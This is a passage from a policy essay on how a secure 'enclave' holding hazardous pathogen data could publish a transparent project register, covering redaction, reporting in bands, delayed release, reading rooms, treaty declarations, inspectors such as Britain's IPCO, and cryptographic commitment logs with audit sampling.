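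Redaction works best for privately funded projects, because there is no public grant to match them with. But the register may be the only public record of these projects, so removing the company's name can leave outsiders with almost nothing to examine. For a publicly funded project, removing the name often achieves little, and the public can find much of the missing information elsewhere.

### Leaving out the topic

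An enclave has more reason to remove details of the pathogen, the capability, the dataset and the hazard level from an entry. The shortened entry might then record that in 2027 University U, with Company V, received two years' access for a publicly funded project on vaccine design, and that the committee imposed conditions.

A reader could check whether Company V exists, whether it is under sanctions, and whether anyone on the committee works at University U, but could not judge whether the scientific question justified the risk or whether the team needed such dangerous data to answer it. Most members of the public would lose less than it seems, because only a specialist could judge those things even from a full entry. Scientists outside the enclave would lose more, because they could not spot duplicated work or warn the committee about a flawed plan.

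Readers can also use the grant database to infer a project's topic from its institution. If University U has six current grants in virology, a reader who knows that it uses the enclave can narrow the topic to six possibilities. At a small institute with one virologist, naming the institution reveals the topic. The operator would have to apply its minimum number of candidates to topics as well as institutions, and might sometimes have to describe a small institute only by its country and type.

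A purpose chosen from a fixed list would be a better substitute for the missing details than a vague title written by the applicant, like the one in Michigan State University's minutes. The EU's form for animal experiments, reproduced in the *Template for the submission of non-technical project summaries* from Lithuania's State Food and Veterinary Service, requires applicants to choose from categories such as basic research, toxicity testing and training. An enclave's list could include vaccine design, diagnostics, outbreak monitoring and the screening of DNA orders.

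Fixed categories let readers compare and count projects, and they prevent applicants from accidentally revealing a hazardous idea through their wording. But a category like "basic research" could cover almost anything. If 30 of 40 projects were listed under it, readers could no longer tell from the register why people use the enclave.

Bruce recommends that a lay person agree to each animal research summary before the institution submits the application. An enclave would need both a lay person, who will usually ask for more detail, and a biosecurity specialist, who will usually ask for less. It would also need a rule for settling their disagreements. Otherwise the specialist will probably always prevail, because people will be reluctant to overrule a warning about a pandemic.

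### Totals and bands

A total hides individual projects, but a small total can still reveal information about one of them. Suppose an enclave reports three projects on bat-borne viruses in March and four in June, and University U announces in May that it has gained access. Readers can infer that University U is probably studying bat-borne viruses. Statisticians call this differencing, and one defence is to publish a range instead of an exact number.

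American law lets companies report some surveillance demands in ranges. With a national security letter, the FBI can demand information about a company's customers without a judge's approval and forbid the company to reveal that it received the letter. *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, a section of the U.S. Code, still allows the company to report how many letters it has received in bands of 1,000, starting at 0–999, so a reader cannot tell whether it received one letter or 900.

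The law also lets companies report in narrower bands if they give less detail of other kinds. According to PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders*, a company can use bands of 500 twice a year, bands of 250 if it combines different types of order into one figure, or bands of 100 if it combines them and reports only once a year.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has also published its own yearly statistics on national security letters and other surveillance powers since 2014, according to its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. The public can therefore follow the overall scale of surveillance even though each company's figures are imprecise.

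It is hard to say whether the bands prevent any harm. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish more precise figures. The government argued that these would show adversaries which services to avoid, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in 2023. Much of the evidence was classified, so outsiders cannot assess how real the danger was.

These bands would be useless for an enclave with 40 projects, because every figure would fall between 0 and 99. An operator could instead publish the exact total and use bands only for small groups, such as "fewer than five" projects on a given family of viruses. It would then have to check that readers could not work out the hidden number by subtracting the other groups from the total.

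Totals of this kind can show that a system is lax in general, but they are nearly useless for catching a particular bad decision. Readers could use them to calculate the share of applications that the committee refused, the share of projects run by companies, and how both changed over time. A committee that approved 40 out of 40 applications would need to explain why. But a line saying that five companies had access would not reveal that one of them had two employees and an office in someone's home.

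### Publishing later

Delaying publication works for facts that become less dangerous over time. A thief can use a scientist's log-in only while the account is open, so the operator can wait until a team's access ends before naming its members. Similarly, a competitor gains most from learning a company's plans early. Delay does little to reduce attention hazards, because a dangerous topic may be just as dangerous after two years.

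How much the public loses from a delay depends on how long it is compared with a project. Suppose an enclave approves 20 projects a year at a steady rate and each lasts two years, so that 40 are running at any time. With a one-year delay, the register would show half of the running projects, and if the operator waited for each project to finish, it would show none. Historians and auditors could still study the committee's decisions, and readers could still compare papers with approved purposes, but nobody could object to an unsuitable company before it had used the data.

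A single waiting period also doesn't account for differences between projects. One team may post a paper after three months, leaving little reason to hide its topic, while another may never publish. The operator could instead release each field when the reason for withholding it ends. For example, it might list the institution on the day of approval, the scientists' names when their accounts close, and the topic when the team publishes.

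Each withheld field needs a date by which it must be published, because a team that abandons its project or has something to hide may never publish a paper. If the committee decides at that date that the danger remains, as it might for a few topics, it should have to record a new decision to keep the field secret, because a delay that renews automatically amounts to permanent secrecy.

Officials can also make dates less precise by publishing in batches. The Home Office groups its animal research summaries by period, and the batch with the cancer project covers January to March. In the worked example, though, knowing the quarter was enough to choose between the last two universities. A small enclave would probably have to publish once a year for batching to help.

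### Reading rooms for chemical accident scenarios

An operator can make the list harder to search and copy instead of shortening it. The United States has done this with information about chemical plants for more than two decades. Plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan, which includes an estimate of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in a severe accident. The agency intended to publish these estimates online, but security officials and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use them to choose targets. In 1999, Congress passed a law that restricted access.

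People can now read the scenarios in federal reading rooms. Under federal regulations (eCFR), anyone may read a paper copy but may not remove it or reproduce it mechanically. Each person may see the files of up to 10 plants anywhere in the country per calendar month. The allowance is wider for plants near the reader's home or workplace and for more distant plants whose accidents could reach that area. EPA lets visitors take notes, and requires them to show photo identification and sign a form to use the nationwide allowance.

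The rules favour residents over anyone who wants to rank targets. About 12,000 plants have filed plans, so one person reading 10 a month would need a century to see them all. The same limit would give little protection to a small enclave, because one reader could finish a list of 40 projects in four months, and four readers working together could finish it in one month.

Very few people use the rooms. EPA counted 76 visits between 2016 and 2018, down from 227 in its previous reporting period, and none of the state and local agencies it contacted had recorded any visits to their own rooms. EPA had expected a website run by right-to-know campaigners to make visits largely unnecessary, so low attendance does not prove that people had no interest in the plans. Once somebody else makes similar information easy to find, a restricted list seems to lose most of its readers and probably most of its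 protective value.

The restrictions may still have deterred some attackers, who would not want to show a passport, but nobody can measure how many. The passport requirement could also deter honest readers, especially a scientist who wants to criticise the enclave that controls her access to data.

#### Limits on searching

A newer dispute concerns how people search the less sensitive parts of the plans online. EPA proposed changes in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (February 2026). According to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the public tool would lose its map, and people could search it only by county or plant name. Plants would no longer have to give hazard information directly to people who asked for it.

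The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, told EPA that too much transparency can undermine national security. In *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) objected to the limits as a form of information suppression, on behalf of a network that promotes communities' right to know. In July, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* said the tool was offline while the agency considered changes.

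The proposed search would serve a resident who knows which county to look up. Someone who wanted to find the most dangerous plants in the country would have to search more than 3,000 counties. That would deter a person, but a simple computer program could do it unless the tool limited the number of searches.

An enclave could similarly let readers look up an institution without letting them sort projects by topic. A journalist could then check a company she already suspected, but she couldn't use the search to find one she hadn't thought of, like the two-person company medConfidential came across by browsing UK Biobank's whole list. Publishing the full list of institutions, and requiring a search only for the details, would avoid most of this loss.

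The agency also has a tool that lets people enter an address and learn whether a chemical accident could affect it. They get the fact that matters most to them without the agency having to publish an accident scenario. An enclave has no obvious equivalent for the general public, since a pandemic could reach every address.

### When another government reads the register

Foreign governments will also read an enclave's register, particularly if the enclave does work for a defence ministry. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but allows research for protective purposes. Much of the work looks the same whether its purpose is protection or weapons development. For example, a team might study whether a modified virus would defeat a vaccine in order to improve the vaccine or to develop a weapon.

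If a government hides such a project, other governments may assume the worst. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that US agencies had secretly built copies of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ production plant made from commercially available equipment, and planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed. American officials said the work was defensive and that the treaty allowed it. Arms control specialists replied that the United States would have been deeply suspicious if another country had done the same in secret.

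A detailed description of the work can expose a country's weaknesses. An entry about predicting which variants of Agent X could escape a stockpiled antibody treatment shows other governments that the country relies on that treatment and doubts that it will keep working. Removing the scientists' names would not hide this, because the topic itself reveals it.

Members of the convention have tried to manage this with annual declarations, which they agreed to exchange in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Governments report their highest-containment laboratories, plants that make human vaccines and unusual disease outbreaks, and they describe their biological defence programmes. For each main defence facility, the form asks for the location, laboratory size, number of staff, funding sources and general types of microbe under study. It does not require a list of individual experiments or their results.

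Each government decides who may read its declaration. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany publish theirs, while some others share theirs only with fellow members. Restricting access to members may spare a government some awkward questions from its own journalists and campaigners, but it is weak protection against foreign intelligence services, since the convention has more than 180 members and any rival among them can read the declaration.

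In recent years only about half of the members have submitted declarations, and nobody routinely checks them. The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while it was running an enormous illegal weapons programme. The United States omitted the projects revealed in 2001 from its declarations. Even a false or incomplete declaration can be useful, because other governments can compare it with what they learn from satellites, defectors and published papers, and ask about the differences.

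An enclave's register could use the same fields as the form. Foreign governments want to know whether the military is funding the work, which facilities are involved, how large the effort is and whether it is growing. The enclave's operator could publish these facts without naming the variant that worries its scientists most. That would reduce suspicion about an ordinary defensive programme, but a government that already distrusts its rival will want to know what the omitted fields contain.

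## Can outsiders check approvals they are not allowed to read?

An enclave cannot show the fields it leaves out of its register to a rival government or to its own citizens. But it can let a few people read everything on the public's behalf, and it can publish codes that would expose any later change to the records. These readers can judge whether an approval was proper and use the codes to confirm that they are reading the original record.

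### People who read the full record

The simplest arrangement is to put members of the public on the committee that approves projects and have them sign a confidentiality agreement. Similarly, the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 encourages universities to include local residents on the committees that review potentially dangerous research, and mentions non-disclosure agreements as a way to protect sensitive information. A lay member doesn't need to know much virology to ask why a company needs the most hazardous dataset, or to notice that the chair used to work with the applicant.

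The same agreement stops her from telling anyone if the committee ignores her. An enclave could ease this problem by letting lay members publish a short yearly statement, from which a security officer could remove hazardous details but not criticism. Someone other than the operator should appoint the lay members, because the operator would probably choose people who are unlikely to challenge it.

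An inspector from outside the committee can demand any file after the decision. She reads the secret records, then publishes a report that leaves the secrets out.

Legislators have more power than an inspector because they can change the law or cut the budget. In Britain the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, reads secret material about the intelligence agencies and publishes what it can. In December 2025 the committee complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own governance, resources and remit, though it welcomed the first signs of action (ISC, 2025). An enclave would be a small item on such a committee's agenda, so legislators would probably be more useful for hearing an inspector's complaints than for routine checks.

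### Britain's inspector of covert powers

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, is a retired judge who oversees how British intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies use methods such as phone tapping and informers. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, he and the other commissioners may carry out any inspections they consider appropriate, and officials must give them all the documents they require.

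His office, IPCO, works on a far larger scale than an enclave would need. It oversees about 600 public authorities, and in 2024 it carried out 393 inspections and authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants (IPCO, *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024*, 2025). It therefore inspects a system in which it also approves requests, which an enclave should avoid.

The prime minister, not Leveson, decides whether to publish the annual report in full, in consultation with IPCO. Leveson wrote that the 2024 report covered everything he had to say, whereas in previous years he had sent the prime minister some sensitive details separately. In 2023 the foreign secretary denied him certain papers, the first such refusal by a public authority, and the government did not release them until September 2024.

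The public reports contain embarrassing findings. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes IPCO's report for 2025, published in October 2026. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and other devices, some of which may contain intercepted data. Its faulty intelligence had also led officers to stop innocent people at ports or airports on five occasions.

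IPCO reported how serious the mistaken identifications were and attributed them to an unusual software application, but it did not say which application had confused GCHQ. An enclave's inspector could similarly report that the committee had approved two projects without checking the applicants' identities, but not name the viruses the projects studied.

#### How MI5 misled the inspector

IPCO also accepted a false account from MI5, the domestic security service, about a violent neo-Nazi informer known in court as Agent X. In 2020 an MI5 officer told a BBC journalist that the man was an informer, to try to stop a story about him. MI5 later told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informers are.

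According to IPCO (2025), before an inspection MI5 supplies a complete list of the informers it authorised during the period and may point out cases that need attention. The inspectors then choose which cases to read. They had not read this case when MI5 wrote to them in January 2022 about the BBC's interest. When they read it, they found poor records and correctly concluded that MI5 had revealed the man's role. They sent MI5 a draft report for fact-checking in February 2023.

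MI5 denied the finding. Leveson asked for documents from the time. MI5 had none, but it gave firm assurances and copies of its evidence to the High Court. IPCO then removed the finding. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, the final version contained three new falsehoods. IPCO blamed two on MI5's assurances and accepted that the third came from its own reading of the journalist's witness statement.

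The error came to light because the journalist had been on the calls and knew what MI5 had told him. The judge in the case did not know that IPCO had written a report until he made MI5 hand over another secret document that mentioned it.

Leveson's deputy then investigated, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) gives his main findings. The officer who spoke to the journalist had known throughout what he had done, and others in MI5 knew too. Leveson said, "Failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability". The home secretary promised to strengthen oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). In November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, although police can still pass evidence of other offences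 to prosecutors (Reuters, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

Computer Weekly's *MI5 slammed by watchdog* describes an earlier lapse, in which MI5 knew for at least a year about serious risks in its handling of intercepted data before it told the commissioner.

An enclave's inspector would face the same difficulty, because she would choose cases from a list supplied by the operator and often depend on the operator's staff to explain gaps in the files. IPCO's inspectors reached the right conclusion but dropped it because MI5 was confident and had left no record that could prove MI5 wrong. One useful rule would be to count a missing record as a failure in itself, as IPCO did when it strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping. Another would be to publish how many findings the inspector changed after hearing from the operator.

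### How a commitment works

Cryptographic commitments can stop an operator from giving the inspector a shortened list or a rewritten file. A commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about a hidden record but prevents the person who made the code from later passing off a different record as the original. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposed using commitments for the secret orders with which American judges let police obtain people's data from technology companies.

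An enclave could use commitments like this:

1. The committee approves a project, and staff write a record of the applicants, dataset, purpose, conditions, votes and declared conflicts of interest.
2. A computer generates a salt, a long random number that it uses for this record only.
3. The computer joins the salt to the record and puts both through a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. With the common function SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the record gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.
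4. The operator publishes the code and the date in an append-only log, a public list that it can add to but cannot edit without being caught. It keeps the record and the salt secret.
5. Months later, an auditor chooses some entries. The operator gives her those records and their salts, and she computes the codes herself. If a code matches the log, she is reading exactly what the operator committed to.

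The published code is *c* = H(*s* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function, *s* is the salt, *m* is the record and ‖ joins *s* and *m*.

#### Why the salt matters

Without a salt, an attacker could uncover a short record by guessing. Suppose he knows the format and considers 12 institutions, 200 viruses, 10 viral properties and 365 approval dates. These combine into 8.76 million possible records. An ordinary laptop can hash millions of short texts a second, so he could hash them all within seconds and look for a match in the log.

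A salt of 256 random bits gives each record about 10<sup>77</sup> possible codes, far too many for any computer to try. Each record needs its own salt, because an auditor who opened one record could use a shared salt to guess the others.

A salted hash might fail if someone finds a weakness in the hash function. For the most sensitive uses, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments that hide their content even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, such as Pedersen commitments. These could suit facts about a virus that will still be dangerous in fifty years. But an operator with enough computing power could make one of these commitments match a false record.

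Even an unreadable entry shows that the committee approved something on a certain date. Frankle and colleagues point out that in a district with little crime, criminals might change their behaviour if they learned only that a judge had approved surveillance. Adding entries to the register in batches would at least obscure the exact date.

The log is also a good place to post each record's publication deadline. In the design for court orders, judges must post the date when secrecy ends, because American courts often seal an order temporarily and then forget about it.

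#### The logs behind secure websites

Web browsers already depend on append-only logs. When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which were used to spy on people in Iran. In response, Google's engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs that record the certificates that authorities issue.

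These logs turn each entry into a short code called a hash, then hash the codes in pairs until only one, the top code, remains. The top code depends on every entry. If the operator deletes or alters an old entry, anyone who kept an earlier top code can detect the change. Checking that a certificate is in a log of a million requires about 20 codes.

An operator could still try to show different logs to different people. To prevent this, an enclave could send its top code every month to several independent organisations, such as a regulator, a university and a newspaper. They could then compare the codes they received.

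In 2015 Google used Certificate Transparency logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission. Google could do this because anyone can read the logs and it recognised its own domain name, but nobody could spot a suspicious approval in a list of salted codes. The closest equivalent would be for the enclave to give each research team its own record and salt, so the team could check that the operator had logged its approval accurately.

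### How many records should an auditor open?

Suppose that a log contains 200 approvals and that 4 of them are improper, perhaps because a committee member hid a conflict of interest. An auditor opens 40 at random and leaves 160 closed. The chance that the first improper record is among the closed ones is 160 in 200. If it is, 159 closed places remain among the other 199 records, so the chance for the next is 159 in 199, and so on. The chance that she misses all four is therefore:

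(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) ≈ 0.41

Her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.41, or about 59%. The table shows how this changes with the number of records she opens.

| Records opened, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one if 4 are improper | Chance if only 1 is improper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 5% |
| 20 | 35% | 10% |
| 40 | 59% | 20% |
| 50 | 69% | 25% |
| 80 | 87% | 40% |
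| 100 | 94% | 50% |

The row for 50 corresponds to the July 2026 policy, which allows audits of up to 25% of scientists' negative declarations. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of four improper approvals, the auditor would have to open 105 records. If there were only one improper approval, she would have to open 190. Random audits are therefore a good way to detect a committee that often breaks the rules, but not a single corrupt decision.

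The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises an improper approval when she reads it. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding one by reading 40 records falls from 59% to about 34%. A hidden conflict of interest would be particularly easy to miss, since the record would not mention it.

The operator also must not know in advance which records she will choose. She could base her choice on an unpredictable public event after the operator publishes the codes, such as the next national lottery draw. If the operator cannot produce one of the chosen records, she should report that as a failure. She should also add some cases by hand, such as every project run by a new company.

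A small enclave may not need sampling. One that grants 20 approvals a year would take ten years to reach 200, and an inspector could read each one. Sampling would be more useful for the programs that researchers run, because a single request can include hundreds of them, as on OpenSAFELY.

### Projects that never reach the log

A matching code proves that nobody has altered a record since the operator logged it, and the sequence of top codes proves that nobody has removed an entry. The codes do not prove that the operator logged every project, or that a record was true when staff wrote it. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches real events.

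The best remedy for projects missing from the log is to require a logged approval to use the data. The enclave's software would block any job without a logged approval covering its user, dataset and date. Chrome similarly rejects new website certificates that lack proof of logging. A corrupt official would then have to log an improper project before anyone could run it, and an auditor might choose to open that record.

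However, whoever administers that software could switch the check off or copy the data to another machine. An enclave could make this harder by having one organisation approve projects and another hold the keys that unlock the data. In the court system that Frankle and colleagues describe, police and technology companies each see part of what the other does, and either can report false entries to a judge. If the two collude, they can leave a request out of the log. Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to notice the omission when police present the data as evidence.

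Research projects do not end in a trial, so an enclave would need surprise inspections instead. An inspector could compare the approvals with computing bills, lists of active accounts and the tamper-proof audit logs that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. A dishonest administrator would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

The public might be able to check part of this too. Frankle and colleagues use zero-knowledge arguments, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Police can use one to show that a request for data matches some judge's order from the past month without disclosing which order. An enclave could in principle attach to each job a similar proof that the job falls under one of the year's approvals.

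The paper also describes how courts could jointly calculate surveillance statistics without revealing their cases to one another. Several enclaves could use the same method to publish their combined number of projects on one family of viruses. The software ran fast enough for roughly 900 federal judges, but nobody has shown that it would suit an enclave running large AI training jobs.

None of these checks can show that an approval was wise. An auditor might confirm that the committee followed every rule and declared every conflict of interest, even though it let a careless laboratory train a dangerous model. Only someone who understands the project and is willing to disagree with the committee can catch that mistake.

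### Has the problem only moved?

Critics can object that closed checking makes the public trust the checkers instead of the operator. The public cannot read what the lay members, inspector or auditor read, so it cannot tell whether they did their job. The MI5 case supports this objection, because the courts and IPCO were entitled to secret information and still received the same false account.

Shifting trust from the operator to someone else can still be worthwhile if that person has less to gain. An operator may want more users for the fees or prestige they bring, while an inspector with separate funding has no such interest. Several checkers who answer to different bodies are also harder to mislead than one.

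Outsiders can do some of the checking without trusting the auditors. Anyone can confirm that the log has not lost an entry. When the operator publishes a record, anyone can compare it with the code originally logged for it and with the auditor's conclusions. An auditor who expects this comparison has a reason to be careful. Inspectors could also log codes for their own draft reports. That would not have stopped IPCO from dropping its correct finding, but it would have shown the courts that an earlier draft existed.

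Several checkers help much less if they all rely on the same source. IPCO gave weight to evidence that MI5 had already presented to the High Court, so MI5 repeating its own story looked like confirmation. An enclave's inspector should therefore speak to people with independent knowledge, including researchers, former staff and rejected applicants. They would need a protected way to reach the inspector, since many will depend on the operator for access to data.

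There is little evidence on whether people trust closed oversight. Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas (2025), in *Trust without knowledge*, commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,000 British adults and found that trust in the intelligence agencies was fairly high, though people knew little about them. In another survey, of more than 3,000 adults, 79% supported the agencies' use of personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, according to Tech Monitor. Support was significantly lower among young adults, according to the abstract of the study, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*.

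These figures describe attitudes to the agencies and their work, so they cannot show that an inspector earned the trust. Hiscoke and colleagues also cite focus groups that seemed more resigned to surveillance than confident in the people conducting it, and an American study of the water industry in which learning more about an institution did not necessarily make people trust it. They suggest that flattering portrayals of spies in fiction may help the agencies' reputation, an advantage that a new pathogen enclave would not have.
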